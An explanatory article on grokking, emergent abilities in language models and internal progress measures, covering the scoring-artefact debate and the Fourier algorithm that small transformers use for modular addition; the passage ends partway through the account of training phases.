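# Grokking and other sudden changes in neural networks, and whether gradual internal changes precede them

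## What is a sudden change in a neural network, and what would count as gradual progress beneath it?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure sets through repeated small corrections. Its performance usually improves gradually with more training, a larger network, or more data, but sometimes a network does no better than guessing on a task for a long stretch and then becomes good at it within a short one. In grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022, a network fits its training examples perfectly and only much later begins to answer correctly on examples it has never seen. A related term, emergent ability, refers to an ability that smaller or less trained models lack and that appears abruptly in larger or longer-trained ones. Jason Wei and colleagues published a well-known list of these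 abilities in 2022.

The jumps matter for safety because they make it hard to predict what a model will be able to do. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, pointed out that the overall performance of large language models improves smoothly and predictably with size, while particular abilities can appear abruptly. Their examples, such as arithmetic, were harmless, but they warned that harmful abilities might also appear abruptly, after being absent from every smaller model tested. The same concern applies within a single training run. If an ability can appear late, tests of a half-trained model give limited assurance about the finished one, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks. A gradual change inside the network might give warning,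 if there is one and someone knows how to measure it.

### Training, loss and accuracy

Each training step runs some examples through the network, computes the loss (a measure of how wrong the answers were) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which for a single example is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigned to the correct answer. Accuracy is a cruder measure, the share of examples on which the correct answer received the highest probability.

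Loss and accuracy can look very different on the same network. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and $p$, the probability the network assigns to the correct one, rises from 0.30 to 0.40, 0.45 and 0.55 over four checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights. The loss falls from 1.20 to 0.92, 0.80 and 0.60. Accuracy on that question is 0 at the first three checkpoints and 1 at the fourth.

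Researchers hold back some examples, called test data, and never train on them. A network has memorised if it has stored its training examples without learning anything that helps on new ones, and it has generalised if it does well on the test data. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 plus 20 gives 7. They trained the networks on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested them on the rest. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, then climbed to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. The training included weight decay, a rule that steadily shrinks all the weights, and the networks in this experiment did not grok without some pressure of this kind.

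### Transformers, circuits and ablation

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each as a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two kinds of part. Attention heads move information between positions: a head computes how much weight to give each earlier token and copies information from those that get the most. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the list at each position separately. Every part adds its output to a running total, so that, leaving out some technical detail, layer $\ell$ computes

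$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the total on arrival and $h'_\ell$ is the total once the attention heads have added their share. After the last layer the model turns the total into a probability for each possible next token.

Because the contributions add up, a researcher can ablate one of them, meaning remove it or replace it with something uninformative, and see what the model can no longer do. Researchers also use ablation to check a proposed circuit, which is a set of weights and activations (the intermediate values the model computes) that together carry out one identifiable computation. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) do this in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. In one task, a language model that reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue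 with "Mary". They keep the candidate circuit's connections as they are and feed all the others activations from a sentence in which Mary gives the drink. If the model still answers "Mary", the circuit was producing that answer. They looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance while containing at most 5% of the model's connections.

Ablation, which removes a part from a finished model, shows that a behaviour depends on that part, but not that the part's formation caused the behaviour to appear when it did. Testing that requires interfering with the training itself.

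### Training time, model size and amount of data

A jump can appear as training time, model size, or the training data changes. To study training time, researchers follow one network through its checkpoints, as in the addition experiment. To study model size, they compare separate networks with different numbers of weights (also called parameters). The standard example, which Ganguli and colleagues take from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, is three-digit addition. Every model below 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. To study data, researchers keep the network the same size and change the number or mix of examples.

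An ability that appears suddenly during training need not appear suddenly as models get larger. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measured how much better a model predicts a token late in a text than one near the start, by subtracting the loss on the 50th token from the loss on the 500th. In every model with more than one layer, this score improved sharply in a narrow window early in training. After that window, the score was about the same across these models, from a tiny one with two layers to one with 13 billion parameters. Tigges and colleagues similarly found that models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters mostly learned four simple language tasks after similar amounts of training text. They had picked tasks that small models can learn, though, so their result is weak evidence about abilities that only large models show.

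The axes are also easy to confuse in practice. When every training step uses fresh examples, more steps means more data, so it is impossible to tell from that run alone which of the two caused a change. Grokking experiments avoid this problem by reusing a fixed set of examples, so the number of steps increases while the data stays the same. Developers of large language models typically increase size, data and computation together, which makes it very hard to attribute a jump between model generations to any one of these factors.

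How sudden a jump looks also depends on how far apart the measurements are. GPT-3's jump from 8% to 80% is between two models that differ thirteenfold in parameters, with no model of the family in between, so the rise between those sizes could be fairly gradual. Olsson and colleagues saved their small models every 50 steps but their large ones only each time the number of steps doubled, so they could locate the change much less precisely in the large models.

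Machine learning has borrowed the terms "phase transition" and "emergence" from other sciences and loosened their meanings. In physics, a phase transition is a change that becomes truly discontinuous as a system grows without limit, but in machine learning the term often means any abrupt change. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) objects to how "emergence" is used, arguing that in complexity science a property is emergent when it allows a new and simpler description of the system, one that can ignore most of the microscopic detail. Its example is fluid dynamics, which describes a liquid without tracking its molecules. By this standard, a jump in a test score is not evidence of emergence until someone shows that the network's internal organisation has changed, and a gradual reorganisation could qualify.

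### What makes something a progress measure

The idea of measuring hidden progress comes from Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. They trained networks on a task where partial knowledge does not improve accuracy. The input is a string of $n$ random bits, and the correct answer is whether the number of ones among a fixed set of $k$ bits is odd or even. With 50 bits and 3 that matter, there are 19,600 possible triples, and someone who identifies only two of the three relevant bits does no better than a coin flip. Most of the networks stayed at chance accuracy for a long time and then improved rapidly until they made no errors.

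One explanation would be luck: training wanders about until it stumbles on the right bits. In that case some runs should succeed almost at once, since a random search is as likely to hit on its first try as on any later one. Over a million trials, none did. Barak and colleagues then looked at the weights and tracked the furthest distance that any of them had moved from its starting value,

$$\rho = \lVert w_t - w_0 \rVert_\infty,$$

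where $w_0$ stands for the weights at the start and $w_t$ for the weights after $t$ steps. This quantity grew steadily through the stretch in which accuracy and loss showed nothing. Their mathematical analysis explains why it can. From the very first step, the correction that training applies differs slightly between the bits that matter and the bits that do not, and step after step those small differences accumulate.

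Barak and colleagues defined a progress measure as a single number, computed from the state of the training process, that predicts how long the network will take to succeed. Nanda and colleagues gave a stricter version with three conditions. The measure must change more smoothly than the behaviour, start changing before the behaviour jumps, and have a causal link to the jump.

Smooth, early change in a quantity is weak evidence of gradual progress by itself. Many quantities drift during any training run, even one on pure noise, where there is no pattern to learn. (Barak and colleagues made this comparison, and the weights did move differently on noise.) The loss on a broad range of text also falls steadily as language models grow, but Nanda and colleagues point out that it does not explain why a particular ability appears. The causal condition is therefore the most important one, and checking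 it normally requires some knowledge of the mechanism. Nanda and colleagues first worked out how their trained network performed addition. They then measured the loss at checkpoints saved during training, once with only that mechanism kept and once with only that mechanism removed. Both losses changed continuously before test accuracy jumped.

A quantity can meet all three conditions and still be useless as a warning. Researchers had to take apart a finished network to get the addition measures, and Barez and colleagues observe that nearly all the evidence for internal early signs was likewise found in hindsight. When the jump happens across model sizes, "before the jump" has to mean "visible in smaller models", but each model starts from its own random weights, so no circuit grows from one model into the next. A measure that works within a training run may therefore have no counterpart across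 model sizes.

### Four possible answers

One possibility is that the scoring makes the jump. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, puts the point as a short proposition. Let $s(C)$ be some underlying quality of the model that improves smoothly with scale $C$, and let the test report only whether it has passed a threshold $\tau$:

$$A(C) = \mathbf{1}\{s(C) \ge \tau\}.$$

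Then the reported result $A$ jumps from 0 to 1 however smoothly $s$ rises. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this discontinuity belongs to the measurement and not necessarily to the mechanism. The proposition shows only that such a jump can happen, so each reported jump has to be checked separately to see whether it is of this kind. This is fairly easy to do by scoring the same models again with a continuous measure, such as the loss on the correct answer, and seeing whether the jump disappears.

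Rescoring does not remove every jump. Test loss is already continuous, yet in grokking it stays high for a long time and then falls steeply. In this case the behaviour itself may jump while the internals change gradually. Nanda and colleagues concluded this about addition, and Barak and colleagues about hidden bits. This case offers the most hope of a warning, because there is something to watch before the behaviour jumps. Both results come from small networks trained on artificial tasks.

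The internals might instead change as suddenly as the behaviour. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form in the same narrow window of training in which their models become much better at using earlier text. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. If the responsible part appears as abruptly as the ability does, monitoring that part gives little or no warning. But a sharp change in a circuit does not rule out smooth change in its components, because several components may each change gradually while their combined effect appears all at once.

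An apparent sudden jump can also be due to chance. Two training runs can have the same design and data and differ only in the seed, the random number that fixes the starting weights and often the order of the data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that mostly failed. The share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with model size. Someone who trained only one model at each size, as is usual, could easily get a failure at one size and a success at the next, and report a sudden jump.

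The split was still there when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so scoring alone does not produce it. Chance does not explain everything they saw either, because no run succeeded below a certain depth or width, and a group of successful runs appeared abruptly once the models passed that minimum, well before success became typical. Their evidence on real language models is less direct, because training those from scratch many times is too expensive. They instead took trained models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values 80 times, and each time continued training on a mix of news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mix, the half-billion-parameter model's runs split into two groups, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around or above the level of guessing. If large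 models trained from scratch behave the same way, a forecast for the next size up would have to be a probability, and checking it would take more than one run.

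## How much of the suddenness comes from the way performance is scored?

Most discussion of sudden abilities in language models goes back to the graphs in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected test results from several families of models and plotted each model's score on a task against the amount of computation used to train it. The score stays near random guessing over a wide range of computation and then rises well above it. They argued that nobody could have predicted an emergent ability by extending the trend from smaller models, because those models lack the ability.

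In many reported examples of sudden improvement, the model's prompt contained a few solved problems followed by a new one. In arithmetic, Google's LaMDA models, like GPT-3, scored close to zero until they were large enough, which for LaMDA meant 68 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed it even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that the model's basic design might be why. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the design changes they had proposed.

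The same ability can appear at different sizes in different models. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance but the largest LaMDA and GPT-3 models, more than twice as big, did not. They suggest better training data as one possible reason.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022) suggested that scoring might be partly responsible for sudden jumps in performance. A test that gives no credit for a nearly correct answer could make a series of small improvements look like a jump. On six tasks, the paper found that LaMDA's loss fell as the model got larger, even among the small models whose accuracy was close to chance.

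### How exact-match scoring makes a gradual improvement look sudden

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, developed this suspicion into a general explanation. They start from the assumption that the loss on each token falls smoothly as the number of parameters $N$ grows, for example as

$$\mathcal{L}(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha < 0,$$

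where $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. Since the loss is $-\ln p$, the probability of getting a token right is $p = e^{-\mathcal{L}(N)}$, which also rises smoothly. Now suppose that an answer is $m$ tokens long and that the test counts it as correct only if every token is right. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, the probability of a correct answer is

$$p^m = e^{-m\,\mathcal{L}(N)}.$$

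For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

The number of wrong tokens, $m(1-p)$, falls linearly as $p$ rises, while the exact-match score hardly moves at first and then climbs steeply. Raising $p$ by one percentage point adds about 0.02 points to the exact-match score when $p$ is around 0.5, but almost 4 points when $p$ is around 0.9.

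The curve of $p^{10}$ is steep in places but has no break. It can appear to have one when the models are far apart in size, so Schaeffer and colleagues include the scarcity of large models in their explanation.

The independence assumption is false, as they acknowledge. If a model tends to get whole answers right or whole answers wrong, its exact-match score is higher than $p^m$ and rises less steeply. If every answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong, the exact-match score equals $p$ and the scoring adds no steepness.

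Small test sets make the flat part of the curve look flatter than it is. A model that solves one problem in a thousand will score exactly zero on a test of 100 problems about 90% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues generated extra arithmetic problems for the GPT-3 family and found that even the smallest model they tested did better than chance. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci object that the graph of this result has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a large rise look gentle. For the longer answers, accuracy still goes from below 10% to nearly 100% between the smaller models and the largest. The small models had some ability that the original tests had too few problems to detect, but exact accuracy still rose a great deal between one model and the next.

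### Testing the explanation

In their first test, Schaeffer and colleagues had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, then graded the same outputs in two ways. When they counted only fully correct answers, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models got larger. When they counted how many tokens had to be added, deleted or replaced to correct each answer (the token edit distance), performance improved gradually. Since the outputs were identical, the difference between the two curves came from the scoring. However, only four models were available, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so they could not tell whether performance improved smoothly between those two sizes.

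Schaeffer and colleagues next looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that many of the reported jumps came from. They found that more than 92% of the jumps on a list Wei compiled by hand appeared under just two scores, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. If jumps reflect real changes in the models, they should appear under any reasonable score. BIG-Bench often grades the same task in several ways, so the jumps could have appeared under other scores too.

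They also defined a jump numerically, as a case where the full range of a model family's scores is more than 100 times the typical step between neighbouring models. At most 5 of the 39 metrics in BIG-Bench showed any jumps by this definition. Berti and colleagues consider the cut-off of 100 far too strict. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get a ratio of only 8.5, although most people would call that a jump. This is a fair criticism of the 5-in-39 result, but it does not affect the 92% figure, which comes from the hand-made list.

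Schaeffer and colleagues replaced multiple-choice accuracy with the Brier score for LaMDA, whose outputs were public, and the jumps they had selected disappeared. The Brier score measures the squared difference between the probabilities a model assigns to the options and the ideal values, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others.

Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no reports of abrupt abilities. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress photographs and rebuild them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly. They did the same with transformers that classify handwritten characters, by giving credit only when the model got several characters in a row right. (An accuracy cutoff can also produce grokking in very simple linear models.)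 These experiments show that scoring alone can create a jump, but they don't show that it created the jumps in language models.

Schaeffer and colleagues write that nothing in their paper should be read as claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. They also warn that some jumps will appear by luck when there are so many results to search. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes nearly 90,000 combinations.

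### Why multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict

The calculation with $p^{10}$ does not apply to multiple-choice questions, where the model makes a single choice. A follow-up paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), traces how a multiple-choice score arises from the model's probabilities. The evaluation starts with the probability the model gives the correct option out of everything it could have written. It then divides this by the total probability of all the listed options, so that the options' probabilities add up to 1. The option with the highest probability counts as the model's answer.

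One study tested models from five families, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, it measured how closely the models' scores tracked the amount of computation used in training. On the ARC-Challenge science questions, the logarithm of the correct option's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of the questions. When that probability was divided by the total probability of all the options, the share fell to about 40%. Converting the result to right-or-wrong accuracy weakened the relationship further.

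The score on a multiple-choice question also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. It answers correctly if it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly, giving each wrong option 0.2, but incorrectly if it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option. A larger model can even get a question wrong that a smaller one got right, despite giving the correct option a higher probability. For example, the small model might give the correct option 0.01 and each wrong option 0.001, while the larger one gives the correct option 0.05 but one attractive wrong option 0.10.

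These shifts do not cancel out over many questions, because the effect of moving probability between options depends on whether one of them was close to having the highest probability. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as models grow, but for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude. Forecasting accuracy therefore also requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options on each question, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether that is possible.

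The follow-up also qualifies the 2023 paper's advice by showing that a score can change smoothly and still be hard to forecast. The Brier score had smoothed out the jumps in LaMDA, but in the later experiments it was hardly more predictable than the probabilities it is computed from, because it also depends on the wrong options.

A smooth loss can also be misleading as evidence of gradual learning. On three multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the loss fell for both the right and the wrong options as models grew, which they attribute to larger models giving less extreme probabilities. The two losses separated only at around the model size where accuracy rose. For example, a model that knows nothing and puts 99% on one of two options at random has an average loss of 2.31. A model that knows just as little but puts 50% on each option has a loss of 0.69. Its Brier score is also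 better (0.25 instead of 0.49, counting the squared error on the correct option), yet both models are right half the time. The improvement is real, but it comes from less overconfidence and doesn't show whether the model is closer to knowing the answer. Both the Brier rescoring and this analysis used LaMDA models on BIG-Bench tasks, so some of the smooth Brier curves may have the same explanation.

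### Tasks that require complete success

The scoring argument explains why exact accuracy rises steeply if $p$ rises smoothly, but it does not explain why $p$ rises. Wei and colleagues had already pointed out that, in problems with several steps, the way the final answer is graded cannot explain why the individual steps become better than chance. Understanding what changes inside the network therefore requires finding out what made $p$ rise and whether it rose smoothly.

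A more practical reply is that people often need the whole answer to be right. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023), Jason Wei gives the example of 15 + 23, where a user wants 38 and any rule for giving partial credit to 37 would be arbitrary. Berti and colleagues make a similar complaint about token edit distance. If a model says 4237 + 5487 is 2724 instead of 9724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000.

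This reply shows that a jump in exact accuracy can matter, and it is compatible with Schaeffer and colleagues' account of where the jump comes from. The remaining disagreement is about prediction, since knowing that some scores jump does not tell anyone which ones will jump next, or when. Wei accepts that a smooth score would be very valuable if researchers could use it to forecast the exact one, but in 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence that they could. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made the same objection in Quanta Magazine (2024).

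Boaz Barak, one of the researchers behind the hidden-bits experiments, discusses both sides of this question in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a 2023 essay on the blog Windows on Theory. He compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump increases steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost zero to almost certain within a short period, so the sudden change disappears if performance is measured by height.

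Barak nevertheless does not think that all emergent abilities are a mirage. Many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, require every step in a series to succeed. The steepness of $p^m$ then comes from the task, and a different way of grading would not remove it. If a task has 100 steps and the model cannot recover from a mistake, 99% reliability on each step gives it a 37% chance of finishing. Raising the reliability to 99.9% raises that chance to 90%.

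A forecaster who knew the steps could measure each one in small models and calculate performance on the whole task. Barak's main point is that we often do not know how to break a task into such steps, particularly before any model has solved it. We might therefore be unable to predict which new tasks a model will be able to do, even with a perfect forecast of its overall loss. This makes the scoring argument less reassuring, since gradual progress may have been measurable all along without anyone knowing what to measure.

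### Whether a jump is what "emergence" means

Some critics think the dispute over scoring is about the wrong thing. Krakauer and colleagues look for emergence in a network's internal organisation, so they think replacing accuracy with a smooth score neither establishes nor refutes an emergent ability. They would not call it emergence when a computer program does nothing useful until its last line is in place and then works at once.

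They also question the comparison with physics. In a typical physical phase transition, researchers vary one simple quantity, such as temperature. The "scale" of a language model, by contrast, combines its many interdependent weights and a huge body of human writing. Much of a new ability may come from the content of the training text, in which case the network learned it much as it learned everything else.

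The philosopher Vladimír Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, agrees that the debate about scoring misses the point but reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that neural networks' abilities, such as recognising a cat, are genuinely emergent because they come from many simple units working together and nobody can in practice derive them from the behaviour of each unit. This definition covers nearly everything a large network learns, so it doesn't distinguish sudden abilities from gradual ones.

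*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) proposes a test that does not depend on the choice of score. A system's behaviour counts as emergent only if its parts together carry information about the outcome that no part carries alone. The hidden-bits task has this property, since no single bit gives any information about the answer. The test is precise in principle, but there are several incompatible ways to calculate its quantities, and the full calculation becomes intractable with six or more parts. It also addresses a different question from Wei and colleagues', because a small network and a large one could both pass it whether ability rose gradually or suddenly between those sizes.

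### Which jumps remain

The scoring explanation is most convincing for tasks with long answers that a model must get completely right. The clearest case is GPT-3's arithmetic, where much of the jump disappears when researchers give partial credit. Tests with more questions also show that the small models had some ability to do the sums. These results are poor evidence that anything changed suddenly inside the models. Many jumps on multiple-choice tests are doubtful evidence too, because a question counts as wrong until the model gives the right option a higher probability than any other. But a smoother curve can come from less overconfident guessing, so rescoring alone does not show that the ability grew gradually.

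Partial credit does not remove every jump. Wei and colleagues regraded three tasks with every score that BIG-Bench provided, and all of the scores jumped. But some of these scores can change sharply when the answers change only slightly. BLEU, which compares word sequences in an answer with those in a reference text, is zero if no sequence of four words matches, even when shorter sequences do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran simulations in which BLEU and a related score called ROUGE-L-Sum fell sharply after a small increase in errors. Wei's better example uses the loss, which does not have this problem. When LaMDA models convert text from the phonetic alphabet, the loss falls slowly as the models get larger, then starts falling much faster at the size where the other scores jump.

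On some tasks, models get worse over several increases in size and then suddenly get much better. Wei doubts that a different score would make these curves smooth. Exact-match scoring cannot turn steady improvement into a dip, because $p^{10}$ always rises when $p$ does. On multiple-choice tests, though, a wrong option that mid-sized models favor could cause one.

Berti and colleagues describe further cases in which continuous measures still jump, including a test by Du and colleagues that used the Brier score. In another case, Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. Below a certain share of biographies, the models learned almost none of the facts even after seeing each one thousands of times, and above it they learned them quickly. A similar threshold appeared as the models grew. Both thresholds were visible in the loss on held-back text, so neither came from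 grading answers as right or wrong. Researchers have also seen the probability of the correct token jump in Pythia, a family of openly released models.

In the largest comparison in the survey, Sun and Wang analysed 1,186 models on six common benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. However, the models differed in design, training data and later fine-tuning. If each model family improves abruptly at a different size, a curve fitted to all of them together will look gradual.

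To separate these possibilities, *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends supplementing a continuous score by comparing questions of similar difficulty, varying the wording of the prompt, removing the solved examples from it, and looking for progress measures inside the network. Repeating the training with different seeds would also help, because the results of Zhao and colleagues mean that even a sharp bend in a continuous measure may be due to chance.

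## What changes inside a network before it groks?

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on tables of operations such as addition and division modulo 97. Each table gives the answer for every possible pair of inputs. They trained each network on some entries and tested it on the rest. Each number had its own arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn how the numbers relate to each other only from the equations in its training data.

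The best-known example in "Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" is a network that learned division modulo 97 from half of the division table. Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect. The graph's logarithmic time axis makes this rise look steeper than it was, since the network may have spent more steps improving than it had spent on the plateau. Test loss rose for most of the plateau, from about step 100 to step 100,000, and then began to fall.

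The delay was longest when the training set was barely large enough. On a harder task, combining rearrangements of five objects, the network needed about 25–30% of the table to generalise. In that range, removing one percentage point of the data increased the typical time to generalise by 40–50%. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose roughly together. The network never generalised on a few operations, such as $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, in the time allowed, even with 95% of the table.

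Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalise, compared with most of the other training methods they tried. They left it out of the division run to show how late generalisation can begin. That run still grokked, so weight decay is not essential for grokking in general, although the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition did not grok without it or a substitute. They suggest that instabilities in training sometimes have a similar effect to weight decay.

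Power and colleagues also plotted the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition, and found the numbers arranged in a ring. They did not work out how the network used this arrangement.

### How a trained network adds modulo 113

Nanda and colleagues worked it out for a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. They trained the model for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training data) with a weight decay of 1. Each epoch was a single training step because they processed all the training pairs at once.

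The network treats numbers as rotations. Imagine the numbers 0 to 112 spaced evenly around a circle, like the hours on a clock. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and a sum above 112 simply continues past the starting point, as addition modulo 113 requires. The network uses several of these circles, each with a different frequency $k$. On the circle with frequency $k$, the number $a$ has the angle $w_k a$, where

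$$w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}.$$

At frequency 1, consecutive numbers are next to each other. At frequency 14, each is fourteen places further round than the one before.

The calculation has three steps. The embedding, which is the network's table for turning symbols into lists of numbers, supplies the cosine and sine of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$. The attention heads and the MLP then multiply these values together to get the cosine and sine of the combined angle. If $\alpha$ stands for $w_k a$ and $\beta$ for $w_k b$, the formulas are

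$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta,$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta.$$

Finally, the output weights compare the combined angle with the angle of every possible answer $c$. They give each $c$ a score of

$$\sum_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

A cosine has its maximum value, 1, when its angle is zero, so the correct answer gets the highest score at every frequency. The network converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities.

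The same method works by hand for 3 + 6 modulo 7, where the correct answer is 2. At frequency 1, the seven numbers are 51.4° apart, so 3 is at 154.3° and 6 is at 308.6°. The cosine and sine are −0.901 and 0.434 for 3, and 0.623 and −0.782 for 6. The formulas give

$$\cos:\; (-0.901)(0.623) - (0.434)(-0.782) = -0.22,$$

$$\sin:\; (0.434)(0.623) + (-0.901)(-0.782) = 0.97.$$

These are the cosine and sine of 102.9°, which is the position of 2. There are only three different frequencies modulo 7, and adding up their scores gives:

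| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Using several frequencies makes the correct answer stand out. At frequency 1 alone, the wrong answers 1 and 3 would score 0.62. Modulo 113, a wrong answer can score even closer to the correct one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 steps of 14 places come to 112, one place short of a full circle. But the same answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five of the 56 available frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which they call its key frequencies.

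### Testing the explanation by ablation

The weights and activations fit this description closely. The five cosine terms account for 95% of the variation in the network's logits, across all 113 possible answers to each of the 12,769 sums. Of the 512 MLP neurons, 433 mostly follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

Nanda and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the calculation to test whether the network depends on these waves, which a close fit alone does not show. The intact network had a test loss of about $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss substantially, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the network's output was slightly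 harmful.

They also tested the connection between the MLP and the logits. The proposed algorithm needs only ten directions in the MLP's activations, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. Keeping just those ten halved the loss. Removing only those ten raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

Four more networks with the same design but different seeds gave similar results. Each used three or four key frequencies, which differed from run to run. Nanda and colleagues also varied the number of layers, the amount of training data and the modulus, and concluded that every network that had weight decay and generalised used some version of this algorithm. The fit was sometimes worse, though, and in a network trained on 80% of the pairs, the cosine terms explained only 64% of the variation in the logits.

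### Restricted loss and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues call their two progress measures restricted loss and excluded loss. Restricted loss is the loss when the logits contain only the waves that the addition algorithm needs. To compute it at each checkpoint, they broke the logits down into waves over the two inputs, kept the constant part and the waves that depend on $a+b$ at the key frequencies, and set the rest to zero. A low restricted loss means that the algorithm could already give good answers by itself.

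Excluded loss, by contrast, is the loss on the training pairs after the key frequencies are removed and everything else is kept. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so removing a few should hardly affect them. But if the network uses the addition algorithm even for pairs it has trained on, removing the key frequencies should raise the loss a lot.

If $z_t$ stands for the logits at checkpoint $t$, $\bar z_t$ for their constant part and $\Pi$ for the operation that keeps only the relevant waves, the two measures are roughly

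$$L_{\text{restricted}}(t) = L\big(\bar z_t + \Pi z_t\big), \qquad L_{\text{excluded}}(t) = L_{\text{train}}\big(z_t - \Pi z_t\big).$$

Nanda and colleagues used these measures to divide the training run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
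| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

During memorisation, the network learns the training pairs without using the key frequencies. Its training loss therefore falls, and so does its excluded loss, which is measured with those frequencies removed.

During circuit formation, training loss and test loss both stay flat, but excluded loss rises. The network still gets the training pairs right while relying less on memorised answers and more on the addition algorithm. The sum of its squared weights also falls, which suggests that weight decay is causing the change.

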